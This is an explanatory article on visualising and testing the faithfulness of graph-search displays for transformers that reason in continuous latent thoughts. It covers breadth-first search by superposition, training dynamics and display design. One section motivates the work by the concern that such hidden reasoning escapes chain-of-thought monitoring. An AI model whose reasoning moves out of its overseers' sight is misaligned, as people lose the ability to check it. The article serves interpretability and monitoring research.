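# Visualising step-by-step graph reasoning in transformer models, and testing whether the pictures are faithful

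## The task, the models and the meaning of a faithful display

A display of step-by-step graph reasoning repeats a small diagram of dots and arrows in a row, once for each reasoning step of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. In *linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, brighter arrows show where the model places more attention, deeper orange dots overlap more with the model's current internal vector, and blue outlines mark the dots that count as reached. A parallel row shows what a textbook search would do on the same diagram, so readers can compare the two.

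The diagram shows a task in which the model must decide which of two dots can be reached from a starting dot by following the arrows. The model answers without writing any intermediate words. The colours suggest that it works outwards from the starting dot along all branches at once. Judging whether that is right requires some background on the search, the models and how researchers train them.

### Searching a directed graph

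A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. For example, a graph might have six nodes, A to F, and six edges: A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→E. The search starts from a node called the root, which in this example is A. In the reachability task, the model receives the edges, the root and two candidate nodes. Exactly one candidate can be reached from the root by following edges, and the model must name it. If the candidates are E and F, the answer is E, which can be reached through C. F has an edge to E, but no edge leads into F, so it can't be reached from A.

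Breadth-first search solves the task by moving one edge further along every branch at each step. The reachable set at step c contains all nodes that can be reached from the root along at most c edges. The frontier at step c contains only the nodes whose shortest distance from the root is exactly c.

| Step | Edges followed | Frontier | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A | A |
| 1 | A→B, A→C | B, C | A, B, C |
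| 2 | B→D, C→D, C→E | D, E | A, B, C, D, E |

The search ends there, because D and E have no outgoing edges. A depth-first search would follow a single path, perhaps A→B→D, reach a dead end and go back to try C. Written reasoning tends to resemble depth-first search, since a sentence names one node at a time. A vector might represent B and C at the same time, and this possibility drew researchers to the task.

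### From tokens to continuous thoughts

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or, here, the names of nodes. Each token has an embedding, a learned vector (a list of numbers) that represents it. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the positions before it. The vector at one position and layer is called a hidden state.

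Attention governs how much each position takes from the others. Position i computes a query vector q, and every position j up to and including i computes a key vector k. The inner product of the two (multiply matching entries, then add) gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

weight of j for i = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l), with l running from 1 to i.

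These are the attention weights. Position i then adds up another set of vectors, called values, from all those positions in proportion to the weights. A layer usually runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, then passes the vector at each position through a small feed-forward network.

An ordinary language model ends with an output layer that converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token. The model picks a token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. Intermediate steps written this way form a chain of thought. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (chain of continuous thought), which skips the choice of a token and feeds the last hidden state, now called a continuous thought, straight back as the next input. After a fixed number of thoughts, a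 special token switches the model back to words and it gives its answer. Displays are drawn from a trace, which consists of the attention weights and continuous thoughts from one run on one graph.

A thought has the same number of entries as a node's embedding, and the inner product of the two is called the overlap between the thought and the node. If all embeddings were at right angles to one another and a thought were the sum of the embeddings of B and C, its overlap would be positive with B and C and zero with every other node. Superposition means holding several nodes in one vector as a weighted sum of their embeddings. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can run a breadth-first search in this form, but the proof does not establish what a trained model does.

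Models do not easily learn to use continuous thoughts. When Hao and colleagues trained a model directly in its final form, with thoughts in place of all written steps, it answered 76.1% of questions correctly on ProsQA, the benchmark described below. A model trained to answer immediately, with no steps, got 76.7%. A staged curriculum raised the figure to 97.0%. It begins with complete written solutions. At stage k, thoughts replace the first k written steps (one thought per step on ProsQA), and the model must produce the rest of the solution in words. The training loss is computed only on the words after the thoughts, so no example specifies what a thought should contain. Training favours whatever content helps the model predict those words.

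### ProsQA

Most of the evidence comes from ProsQA, a synthetic question set that Hao and colleagues built. It presents graph reachability problems as logic puzzles with invented words. One example gives 23 statements, among them "Tom is a terpus", "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus", and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Each statement is an edge, and Tom is the root. Breadth-first search from Tom finds terpus and dumpus at step 1, four more concepts at step 2, and lempus at step 3. Scrompus can be reached from two other people in the puzzle, Alex and Davis, but not from Tom.

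A program generates the graphs node by node, linking each new node to a few randomly chosen earlier ones and favouring deep nodes to make solutions longer. It keeps the descendants of the root separate from those of a second starting node. The correct candidate descends from the root, and the wrong one descends only from the second node. The program also balances the sizes of the two families so that a model cannot use size as a shortcut. On average, a graph has 23 nodes and 36 edges, and its shortest solution takes 3.8 steps. The dataset has 17,886 training questions, 300 validation questions and 500 test questions.

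The model without any steps scores 76.7%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model searched the graph, which is one reason to examine its internals.

### Two families of model

Zhu and colleagues trained small models from random starting weights, only on the graph task. They write each problem as a string of tokens in a fixed order. The string begins with a start marker, followed by the edges. Each edge takes three tokens: the source node, the target node and a closing edge token. A question marker then introduces the two candidates, and a reasoning marker introduces the root. A graph with m edges needs 3m + 6 tokens, so the six-node example needs 24. The root comes last, and its embedding serves as thought number zero. The edge token matters later because its position collects the source and target of its edge.

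These models, trained from scratch, use a subset of ProsQA whose solutions take three or four steps (14,785 training and 419 test questions). Their curriculum also differs from the original. At stage i the model produces i thoughts and must then name the i-th node of the solution path, so it never has to write out a whole solution. A two-layer model trained this way reaches near-perfect accuracy, while the same architecture with written steps solves about 75% of the problems. Because the curriculum directly trains the model to favour the solution node at each step, the frontier nodes off the solution path are more informative in a display.

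Fine-tuned models start as language models already trained on large amounts of text. Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and gave it the ProsQA sentences unchanged.

| | From-scratch model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random weights | pretrained language model |
| Typical size | 2 layers, about 15 million parameters | GPT-2: 12 layers, 124 million parameters |
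| Input | symbols from a vocabulary of about 40 tokens | sentences |
| Name of a node | one token with its own embedding | a word that may span several tokens |
| Written solutions in training | one node of the path per stage | full solutions first, then shorter remainders |
| Usual way to read a thought | overlap with node embeddings | token probabilities from the output layer |

The difference in the last row makes comparison difficult in practice. When each node is a single token, researchers can directly measure the node's overlap with a thought. For GPT-2, they usually pass the thought through the output layer and see which tokens become probable, a method called vocabulary projection or the logit lens. Alternatively, they let the model continue in words and multiply the probabilities of the tokens that spell a concept.

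Evidence from one family does not carry over to the other. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, studied both families and found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, also identify training from scratch as the key difference between the models of Zhu and colleagues and the ones they studied themselves. But the families differ in input, vocabulary and curriculum as well as in pretraining, so the contrast alone does not identify the cause. Size is unlikely to be the cause, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the same width and number of layers as GPT-2, and those still relied on their thoughts.

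### Why anyone wants a picture

In *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, Linch (2026) writes that chains of thought written as text have an accidental benefit, because people, and weaker models that they trust more, can read them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers invest in monitoring them. They grant that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and warn that it may be fragile, because design decisions can weaken it.

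That concern reached the news in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relayed a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Until then, frontier models kept track of their ideas by writing them down in English, according to *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026).

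Continuous thoughts leave no text. In the two-layer model, each thought is a list of 768 numbers. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model computes, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe note, but a person can at least read it. A display is meant to give people something to inspect in place of text. Graph reachability is a good task for this because the correct search is known at every step and can be shown in a row beside the model's own, which is not possible for most questions people ask a language model.

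### Three questions about faithfulness

A display is faithful if the quantities it shows are the ones that the model's computation uses, in the way the picture suggests. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, distinguish information that an observer can extract from a model's internal states from information that has a causal effect on its behaviour. They argue that claims about a reasoning mechanism need matched controls and causal tests. For a graph display, this comes down to three questions:

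1. Is each drawn number what its label makes it out to be?
2. Is the pattern absent from models that lack the mechanism?
3. Does changing the drawn quantity change later steps as the algorithm predicts?

The answers can differ for the same picture. For example, a picture may show the attention weights exactly, even though the model gets its answer from the prompt and would give the same answer without any thoughts.

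Labels need checking because the measured quantity differs from the graph concept in the label. Orange may stand for "frontier", but the number behind the colour is an overlap between a thought and a node's embedding. When the embeddings of two nodes point in similar directions, a thought that contains only one of them overlaps with both, so the drawing also shades a node that was never part of the sum. The blue outline depends on a cut-off that the person making the display chooses. An attention weight gives the share that a position contributes to a sum, but the value vector at that position may carry little useful information.

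Controls address a different risk, that a correctly labelled pattern has another source. If the proposed mechanism is the feeding back of thoughts, a matched control is a model with the same training but no feedback. Aswal and colleagues used a control that kept the curriculum but replaced the fed-back vectors with learned tokens that were the same for every question. If that model produces the same picture, the picture is not evidence for the feedback, because the pattern may come from the curriculum or the method of measurement.

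Interventions test whether the model's computation depends on the drawn quantity. An ablation removes part of the computation, for instance all the thoughts, and shows whether the answer changes. An injection adds a chosen vector to a thought and allows a more exact prediction. In the six-node graph, adding the embedding of F at step 0 should make the search start from A and F together. Breadth-first search would then reach E at step 1, along F→E, one step earlier than before, but would still reach D at step 2. If the overlap with E rises early and the overlap with D does not, the thought is behaving like a list of nodes to expand. If every overlap shifts, or the answers get worse, the injection has disturbed the model without confirming the algorithm. Even a clean result may not settle which algorithm the model uses, because several explanations can fit the same set of interventions, as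 Aswal and colleagues caution.

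## The search algorithm that a two-layer transformer could run

Testing whether a model runs breadth-first search requires an exact account of how a transformer could run it. Zhu and colleagues presented one at NeurIPS 2025. They set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand, rather than training them, so that each continuous thought holds exactly the nodes reached so far. Their construction gives a definite number for every edge and node that a display might colour.

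The example throughout is a small graph with seven nodes and six edges: r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c, b→d and m→n. The root is r, and the candidates are d and n. The answer is d, which r reaches through b. The only edge into n comes from m, and r cannot reach m. N stands for the number of nodes, since n names a node here.

### Layer 1 copies the edges

Every vector in the construction has four blocks. The content block holds a token's embedding. Two blocks, called buffers, start empty so the model can copy other embeddings into them. The last block encodes the position in the sequence.

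The token embeddings are assumed to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two are at right angles. A node's embedding therefore has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with every other embedding. This requires a block to have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. For a vocabulary of about 40 tokens, the content block and the buffers need about 120 dimensions in total. The trained two-layer model has 768, which is enough. But training doesn't force learned embeddings to be at right angles, and some in the trained model overlap strongly.

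The first layer has five attention heads of the same design, which Zhu and colleagues call an attention chooser. Each head is set to one type of token and one distance. If the current position holds that type of token, the head puts almost all its attention on the position that distance back. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is zero, so the head copies nothing.

The position block makes this possible. It encodes positions with sines and cosines, and the inner product of two encodings is largest when the positions are the same. A fixed rotation shifts an encoding by any chosen number of places, so rotating the keys by two places, for example, makes the score peak two positions back. A second term in the score favours the start marker and vanishes only when the current token is of the right type. Zhu and colleagues also give a version for rotary position embeddings,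 a more recent scheme that many language models use.

At each edge token, one head copies the edge's source into the first buffer, and another copies its target into the second. After layer 1, the token that closes the edge b→d therefore holds b in the first buffer and d in the second. Two more heads copy the candidates d and n to the reasoning marker. The fifth copies the last thought to the answer token, which marks the end of the thoughts. A continuous thought matches none of these token types, so it passes through layer 1 unchanged.

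### Layer 2 expands the search by one edge

The second layer needs only one head. The thought's content serves as the query, and the source stored at each edge token serves as the key, multiplied by a constant τ. Writing V_c for the reachable set at step c and |V_c| for its size, the score of an edge is:

score = τ / √(3|V_c|) if the source is in V_c, and 0 otherwise.

The 3 appears because an edge token now holds three embeddings and the model scales the whole vector to length one. An edge is active if its source is in V_c. When τ is large, the softmax divides nearly all the attention equally among the active edges. The head then reads each active edge's target from the second buffer and adds it to the thought. Apart from a small error, the weight of node v at this point is:

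1/√|V_c| if v was already in V_c, plus (active edges into v) / (√3 × all active edges).

In the example, thought 0 is the embedding of r, with weight 1. Two edges are active, r→a and r→b, and each adds its target node to the thought with weight 1/(2√3), or 0.289. A feed-forward network then sets every weight above a small threshold to 1 and every other weight to 0. Finally, the model divides the vector by its length, so thought 1 holds r, a and b, each with weight 1/√3, or 0.577.

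The next step shows why the network has to even out the weights. All three reached nodes have outgoing edges, so five edges are active, and each adds 0.115.

| Node | Active edges into it | Weight before the feed-forward network | Weight in thought 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 0.577 | 0.447 |
| a | 1 | 0.693 | 0.447 |
| b | 1 | 0.693 | 0.447 |
| c | 2 | 0.231 | 0.447 |
| d | 1 | 0.115 | 0.447 |
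| m, n | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Node c gets twice as much weight as d because two of its parents have been reached, and a and b gain a little because r→a and r→b are still active. The network removes these differences by setting all five weights to 1/√5, or about 0.447.

Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at 1/(4N), which is 0.036 here. Their proof contains a slip. It bounds the weight of a new node using the number of different targets, but the attention is shared among active edges, which may outnumber the targets. In the example, their bound for d is 0.144 and its actual weight is 0.115, which is still above the threshold. But in a dense graph with more than about 2.3N active edges, the weight of a node with a single incoming edge would fall below 1/(4N), and the network would delete the node. A threshold of 1/(4N²) repairs the proof, because a larger τ can make the error in the attention as small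 as necessary. An average ProsQA graph has 36 edges, which is well within the original limit.

### The lemma, the theorem and the number of steps

The central lemma states that suitable weights exist for which every thought has the form:

thought c = (1/√|V_c|) × the sum of the embeddings of all nodes in V_c.

The proof is by induction. Thought 0 is the root's embedding, and V_0 contains only the root, so the formula holds at the start. Suppose it holds for thought c. Layer 1 does not change the thought, and layer 2 adds the target of every edge whose source is in V_c. The thought now contains the nodes in V_c and those one edge beyond, which together make up V_(c+1). The feed-forward network gives these nodes equal weights and removes everything else, and dividing by length then produces the formula for thought c+1.

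The answer token then compares the candidates. Its buffer already holds the last thought, which encodes the reached nodes, and in layer 2 the token attends to the reasoning marker and copies both candidates. The feed-forward network converts each set of nodes to zeros and ones and adds the two. In the example, d scores 2 because it is both a reached node and a candidate. The other candidate, n, scores 1, as do the other reached nodes, r, a, b and c. The output layer picks d, which has the largest score.

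After only one thought, the search would have reached neither candidate, and the two would tie. Extra thoughts don't change the result, because the reachable set stops growing once the search has finished. In the example, thought 3 is identical to thought 2.

The theorem is that, for any maximum input length and maximum number of nodes, one fixed set of weights picks the right candidate for every graph within those limits, as long as the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter. The diameter is the greatest distance from any node to another that it can reach, and it is always smaller than N.

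The best bound Zhu and colleagues could cite for written reasoning comes from William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who showed in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem in O(N²) written steps. An average ProsQA graph has 23 nodes, so N² is 529, although big-O notation gives only the growth rate and leaves out constant factors. The comparison is between two methods that work, and nobody had shown that written reasoning needs that many steps. Zhu and colleagues list such a proof as future work.

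Xu and Sato (2026) reached a more general result in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. They describe a calculation as a graph whose nodes are operations. Written reasoning can carry it out in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations, while continuous thoughts need a number proportional to the depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. This requires a model whose size grows with the number of operations. They also prove that when the number of steps is a fixed power of log N, continuous thoughts can solve strictly more problems than written reasoning, provided that a standard unproved assumption about circuits holds. However, written reasoning can sample words at random, which lets a model estimate certain counts that deterministic thoughts cannot, again under an unproved assumption.

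Xu and Sato's experiments suggest the same conclusion, but they tested looped transformers, which they found easier to train, instead of Coconut. A looped transformer feeds the hidden states at all positions back into the model, rather than only the last one. On graphs with 32 nodes, a looped model judged whether one node could reach another with 95.8% accuracy after four loops and 99.0% after six. A model that wrote out its steps scored 81.4% with 16 steps, 88.2% with 32 and 100% with 64.

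### What a display should show

The construction fixes the value of every channel in the display from *linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning*, which takes its edge colours from the second layer's attention. For the example graph, the values are:

| | Thought 0 | Thought 1 | Thought 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the thought (edge colour) | r→a and r→b: 1/2 each | r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c and b→d: 1/5 each | the same five edges: 1/5 each |
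| Overlap with the thought (node shading) | r: 1 | r, a, b: 0.577 | r, a, b, c, d: 0.447 |
| Reached nodes (outline) | r | r, a, b | r, a, b, c, d |
| Stays at zero | m→n and every node except r | m→n, c, d, m, n | m→n, m, n |

The root's orange fades from one panel to the next, although the root stays in the thought. A thought always has length one, so each node's share shrinks as more nodes join. The edge colours fade for a similar reason. Rescaling the colours in each panel would hide both effects and make all reached nodes look equally bright throughout.

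The outline is the easiest channel to get right. In the example, any cut-off between 0 and 0.447 picks out exactly the reachable set at every step. Outlining a fixed share of the highest-scoring nodes works less well, because all the reached nodes tie and the reachable set keeps growing.

These predictions differ from the reference row that *linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning* draws above the model's row. The reference row shades only the frontier in full orange and highlights only the edges the search is currently crossing. At step 2 of the example, it would shade c and d and leave r, a and b unshaded. The construction gives all five nodes the same shade and keeps attending to r→a and r→b, which the search crossed at the start. A model that ran the construction perfectly would therefore look wrong when compared with the reference row.

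A model could still search if each thought held only the frontier, since expanding the frontier gives the next set of nodes. But it would lose earlier nodes as the search moved on. In the example, c and d have no outgoing edges, so the thought would be empty by step 3 and the model could no longer identify d as the answer. Under the construction, the overlap with d stays at 0.447 however many thoughts follow. Running a few more thoughts than the question requires would distinguish the two algorithms, though a model might also fail because its training never included the extra thoughts.

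Equal weights are the least essential part of the construction. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence of Superposition*, for a simplified model, that if a thought gives positive weight to every reached node and zero to all others, the next thought contains exactly the next reachable set, whatever the individual weights. The construction evens out the weights with an abrupt step from 0 to 1, which ordinary transformers do not contain. Uneven shading among reached nodes is therefore weak evidence against this kind of search, and trained models do favour the frontier. Overlap with m or n is stronger evidence against it, because the algorithm cannot put those nodes into a thought.

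### Whether training finds the algorithm

The theorem doesn't explain why training should find such weights, especially since Coconut's training examples show only one path through each graph. Zhu and colleagues studied that question in *Emergence of Superposition*.

They simplified the model until its training could be analysed mathematically. Layer 1 already copies the edges, and layer 2 has attention but no feed-forward network. The attention is linear, which means that the model uses the raw scores without a softmax. They also average over all ways of relabelling the nodes, so that no node is special. A single number, the index-matching logit μ, then governs the search. (A logit is a raw score before any softmax.) It measures how strongly a node in the thought responds to an edge that starts at that node. One step of the simplified model gives:

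new weight of v = old weight of v + μ × (sum of the old weights of v's reached parents).

At μ = 0 the thought never grows. Any positive μ brings in every node that is one edge away.

A softmax over the new weights gives each node a probability, and the loss falls as the next node on the solution path becomes more probable. Zhu and colleagues show that μ then changes at a rate proportional to:

d* − F(μ).

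Here d* is the number of edges from reached nodes to the correct next node. F(μ) is the average of the same count over all nodes, weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. A larger μ moves probability towards nodes with more of these edges, so F(μ) rises with μ. Training increases μ as long as d* is greater than F(μ), and μ stops growing when the two are equal.

In the example graph, suppose the model is expanding thought 1 and the correct next node is d, which has one reached parent, while c has two. At μ = 0, F is 0.70, so μ rises until F equals 1, at about μ = 1.15. At that point, c is about twice as probable as d. If μ were 10, c would be more than 300 times as probable as d and would have nearly 99% of the probability. The model would have almost ruled out the correct branch because c has more incoming edges. This would raise the loss, which keeps μ from growing that large.

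This is how Zhu and colleagues explain superposition. The number of incoming edges is a local feature and a weak indicator of which branch leads to the target. μ stays bounded and several branches keep comparable weights unless the correct node has the most reached parents. In that case, μ grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the training time. It also grows without limit under an alternative loss that rewards probability on any node in the next reachable set. That loss does not penalise the model for preferring c to d, because both are acceptable.

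A large μ is a danger in the simplified model, although τ, which plays the same part in the hand-built model, can be as large as one likes. In the hand-built model, the softmax shares attention equally among the active edges, so c can receive at most twice as much as d, and the feed-forward network removes that difference. The simplified model has neither safeguard, so a large μ directly affects its probabilities. Trained models have both a softmax and feed-forward networks, so the danger may be smaller for them than the theory suggests.

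### What the training experiments measured

Zhu and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture on the same subset of ProsQA, but shuffled the node labels. The first training stage lasted 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and each later stage 25. To track μ, they measured how much higher the second-layer attention logits were on edges leaving the frontier than on all other edges.

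For the first thought, this gap rose steadily and levelled off at around 60 after about 125 epochs. In the second stage, the model learned to expand the second thought in far fewer epochs. The same pattern appeared in the third and fourth thoughts before the model had trained on more than two thoughts. This suggests that it had learned a general, repeatable expansion step, as the algorithm requires. The model's final test accuracy was 96.2%.

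They also trained a model with a breadth-first loss, adjusted to reward only new frontier nodes so that the model could not output the root every time. Its gap for the first thought grew much faster and had not levelled off after 150 epochs, as the theory predicts for that loss. Yet its test accuracy was higher, at 99.0%. A bounded logit may explain why superposition appears when training shows only one path, but this model answered well without one.

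A gap of 60 is bounded but still large. Even if it were the total over all eight heads, the average would be 7.5 per head, enough to favour a frontier edge over a non-frontier edge by about 1,800 to 1. The trained model therefore separates frontier edges from other edges very sharply, and any balance between branches has to come from how it divides attention among the frontier edges.

The results also agree less closely with the theorem than they appear to. The first thought expands only from the root, and each child of the root has exactly one edge from it. The correct node therefore always ties for the most reached parents, and in that case the theorem predicts unlimited growth under the ordinary Coconut loss too. If the edges measured for the first thought are those leaving the root, as the description suggests, something outside the simplified model must have caused the plateau.

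Further runs varied one setting at a time. Models with two, four and eight layers reached accuracies of 98.8%, 97.3% and 96.5%, while a twelve-layer model reached 67.4%. A longer first stage and a lower learning rate raised the twelve-layer model to 99.6%, so the extra depth had made training harder but had not made the task unsolvable. Halving the width to 384 reduced accuracy to 62.0%, even though the blocks of the construction need fewer than 384 numbers. In the four-layer model, the first layer copied the edges as in the construction, and the hidden states overlapped more with reached nodes from the second layer onwards.

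Zhu and colleagues analyse the answer stage separately. In their simplified model, a node's final score is its weight in the last thought times a strength μ_A, plus a bonus μ_R if the node is a candidate. Only the correct candidate gets both. The bonus matters most when the weights are uneven. If c had a weight of 0.8 in the last thought and d only 0.3, μ_R would have to exceed half of μ_A for d to win. They prove that training increases μ_A and μ_R without limit, in a ratio that gives the correct candidate the highest score. In the experiment, both rose together but levelled off after about five epochs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the thoughts were still changing during this stage, whereas the theory holds them fixed.

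The trained models did not always add the bonus the way the construction does. In some runs the answer token read the candidates from the reasoning marker, as designed. In others it attended to the candidates directly in layer 1. In a third pattern, which matters more for displays, the positions that hold the thoughts copied the candidates in layer 1, and the answer token read them from there in layer 2. If part of that copy carries over into the next thought, the unreachable candidate n would overlap with the thought because the question mentions it, and the display would shade a node that the search never reached.

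## Drawing one reasoning trace on its graph

The hand-built transformer gives an exact value for every edge and node at every step, so a drawing of a trained model's trace can be compared with those values. Zhu and colleagues mostly published averages over their test set. The one individual example they drew is an attention map of the first layer, where each edge token places nearly all its attention on its own source and target. The map suggests that the model copies edges as intended, but it doesn't show the search, which happens in the second layer.

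Jan Bauer drew the search on single graphs in *linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning*, published on LessWrong on 30 January 2026. Bauer wrote a viewer for the thoughts and attention of Zhu and colleagues' two-layer model. The project took about 20 hours and was part of an application to work with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda through MATS, a training programme in AI safety. Bauer remarks at the start of the post that the results seem strange.

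In Bauer's grid, columns are reasoning steps, and the model's row sits below the correct search.

| Part of the drawing | Correct search | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Edge colour | highlighted while the search crosses the edge | normalised second-layer attention, brighter for more |
| Node fill | full orange for the frontier | deeper orange for a larger overlap with the current thought |
| Blue outline | the node is in the reachable set | the node has been among the top 2.5% of overlaps at some step |
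| Label colour | brown for the root, green for the reachable candidate, red for the unreachable one | the same |
| Title | no comparison | the candidate with the larger overlap |

### Graphs with an unreachable chain

Bauer generated new graphs to control their depth and branching, instead of taking graphs from ProsQA. Each has a root r, a target t at a fixed distance from r, and a wrong candidate n. A chain of three more nodes leads to n, which Bauer calls pppn, ppn and pn, where each p means "parent of". There is no path from r to n or to any node in the chain. A second generator builds graphs in layers, closer to those in ProsQA, with a controlled amount of branching and merging.

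Some graphs also have trap edges, which run from n into the part of the graph that r can reach. A trap edge doesn't help r reach n, because it points the wrong way. But a model that ignored edge direction could follow it backwards to n, so these graphs are harder to solve with only a rough sense of which nodes are connected.

A small graph of this kind has eleven nodes and ten edges: r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d, c→t, d→e, p3→p2, p2→p1, p1→n and n→e. The nodes p3, p2 and p1 are the chain, and n→e is the trap edge. Apart from that edge, the two branches below r have the same shape. The last two columns give the values the hand-built weights would produce.

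| Step | Frontier | Edges the search crosses next | Nodes reached | Attention on each active edge | Overlap with each reached node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | r→a, r→b | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | a, b | a→c, b→d | 3 | 1/4 | 0.577 |
| 2 | c, d | c→t, d→e | 5 | 1/6 | 0.447 |
| 3 | t, e | none | 7 | 1/6 | 0.378 |

### The procedure

The following steps produce this kind of display. Where Bauer's post does not specify a detail, the steps use the method of Zhu and colleagues or the simplest option.

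1. **Generate the graph.** Build equal branches from r, make the end of one branch t, and add the chain that leads to n. Add a trap edge if wanted. Run an ordinary breadth-first search from r, store the distance of every node, and check that n and the chain have none.
2. **Assign tokens.** Give each node its own token from those the model saw in training, chosen at random.
3. **Write the prompt.** The start marker has position 1. Edge i has its source at position 3i − 1, its target at 3i and its edge token at 3i + 1. With m edges, the question marker is at 3m + 2, the candidates are at 3m + 3 and 3m + 4, the reasoning marker is at 3m + 5 and the root is at 3m + 6. In the example, m is 10 and the root is at position 36.
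4. **Run the model.** Take the final hidden vector at the last position and append it as the next input. Repeat this at least as many times as there are steps from r to t. Thought c then has position 3m + 6 + c. Save each thought, and save the second-layer attention weights at its position for every head.
5. **Score the edges.** For edge i at step c, add the attention from thought c to positions 3i − 1, 3i and 3i + 1, over all heads. Divide by the largest score and convert the result to a colour. Bauer used a scale called viridis, which runs from dark purple to yellow.
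6. **Score the nodes.** Compute the inner product of thought c with each node's embedding, and use it to set the strength of the orange fill.
7. **Draw the outlines.** Outline the top 2.5% of overlaps at each step, and keep every outline in the later panels.
8. **Write the title.** Compare the overlaps of t and n with the current thought, and name the candidate with the larger one.
9. **Draw the correct search above.** At step c, fill the nodes at distance c, outline those at distance c or less, and highlight the edges that leave the frontier.
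10. **Ask for the answer.** Append the answer token after the last thought and record which candidate the model picks. Bauer did not do this.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the attention from thought c helps produce thought c + 1. A panel can pair a thought with the attention from it, as here, or with the attention that helped produce it. Using different pairings in different rows would make a correct model look one step early or late.

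### What the edge colours combine

The second layer has eight heads, and each head's weights sum to 1 over everything it attends to, so an edge can score at most 8. The model adds the outputs of its heads, which is a reason for the display to add their weights. But the sum hides which heads attend to which edges. Suppose one head attends only to r→a and another only to r→b. Each edge then gets a score of 1 from the pair, the same as if both heads split their attention equally between the two edges. In the first case, however, removing one head could stop the model from searching one of the branches. Separate panels for each head would distinguish the two cases.

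Adding up the attention to an edge's three tokens causes a more serious problem. The source of an edge comes before its target in the prompt, so the source position can't hold the target. A thought that attends to the source token can collect the source again but not the target, yet the display would still brighten the edge. Drawing only the attention to the edge token would be closer to the algorithm, though the target position can also hold both ends of the edge, and a trained model might use that position instead.

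Bauer calls the plotted quantity "normalized linear attention" but does not specify how it combines the heads or whether the normalisation covers one panel or the whole trace. Scaling each panel by its own largest value would make late steps easier to read but hide the fading expected from the hand-built weights. Scaling all panels by the largest value in the trace would allow comparison between steps, and the active edges at step 3 of the example would be a third as bright as those at step 0.

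The panel scale can also make noise look like a pattern. A head with nothing useful to read often puts its attention on the start marker. If all eight heads did so and left a total of 0.02 for the edges, the panel scale would still colour the highest-scoring edge bright yellow. The graph doesn't show attention to the start marker, the candidates or earlier thoughts. A number in the title, such as the share of all attention that falls on edges, would warn readers when the colours represent very little attention.

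### How to shade a node

The inner product of a thought and a node's embedding is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. In the hand-built model all lengths are 1, so the inner product equals the cosine and can't exceed 1. Zhu and colleagues report mean inner products above 9 for some groups of nodes in the trained model, so its vectors can't all have length 1. If one node's embedding is twice as long as another's and at the same angle to the thought, its inner product is twice as large, and the display shades that node more deeply.

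Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine and removes this effect. The cosine is better for showing whether a thought points towards a node, but the inner product is closer to what an output layer calculates when it scores tokens. Standard GPT-2 reuses the token embeddings in its output layer. In any model that does this, the inner product with a node's embedding equals the node's logit, so the shading would be a vocabulary projection drawn on a graph.

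The second layer chooses edges by multiplying the thought by a query matrix and each edge token by a key matrix, then comparing the results, so neither number is exactly what it uses. The matrices could enlarge some directions and suppress others. In the hand-built model they preserve the overlaps up to a constant factor, but trained matrices might not. One reason to draw both channels together is that a deep orange node whose outgoing edges stay dark would be a sign that the model holds the node in its thought without expanding it.

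The colour scale also needs a rule for negative overlaps. Suppose four nodes have overlaps of 5, 1, 0 and −1. Stretching the scale from the smallest value to the largest gives the third node about 17% of full orange, although its overlap is zero. Cutting the scale off at zero leaves it white. If the question is whether an unreachable node has any overlap at all, this choice can determine whether the picture appears to show one.

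### The blue outline and the title

The outlines on the correct row mark the reachable set, while those on the model's row follow the 2.5% rule. Bauer's caption defines that rule as the top 2.5% of "states u", and elsewhere in the post u stands for any node. But Bauer doesn't specify whether the 2.5% is taken from the nodes in the graph or from every token in the vocabulary, which changes what the model's outlines mean.

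Both readings give nearly the same result: the display adds at most one outline per step. In a vocabulary of about 40 tokens, 2.5% is one token. In a graph of 23 nodes, the average for ProsQA, 2.5% is less than one node, and a percentile cut-off would keep only the top node. If the rule instead pooled the scores for 40 tokens over four steps, it would select four scores, possibly all from the same step.

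Outlining one node per step can't represent a breadth-first search. In the example, steps 0 to 3 would yield at most four outlined nodes, although seven are reachable from r. Zhu and colleagues found that trained models favour the nodes on the solution path. If such a node had the highest overlap at each step, the outlines would mark r, a, c and t. The picture would then suggest that the model followed a single path to its target, even if the thoughts also held b, d and e at slightly lower strength. The rule can also outline too much, because a node that has the highest overlap once by accident keeps its outline to the end.

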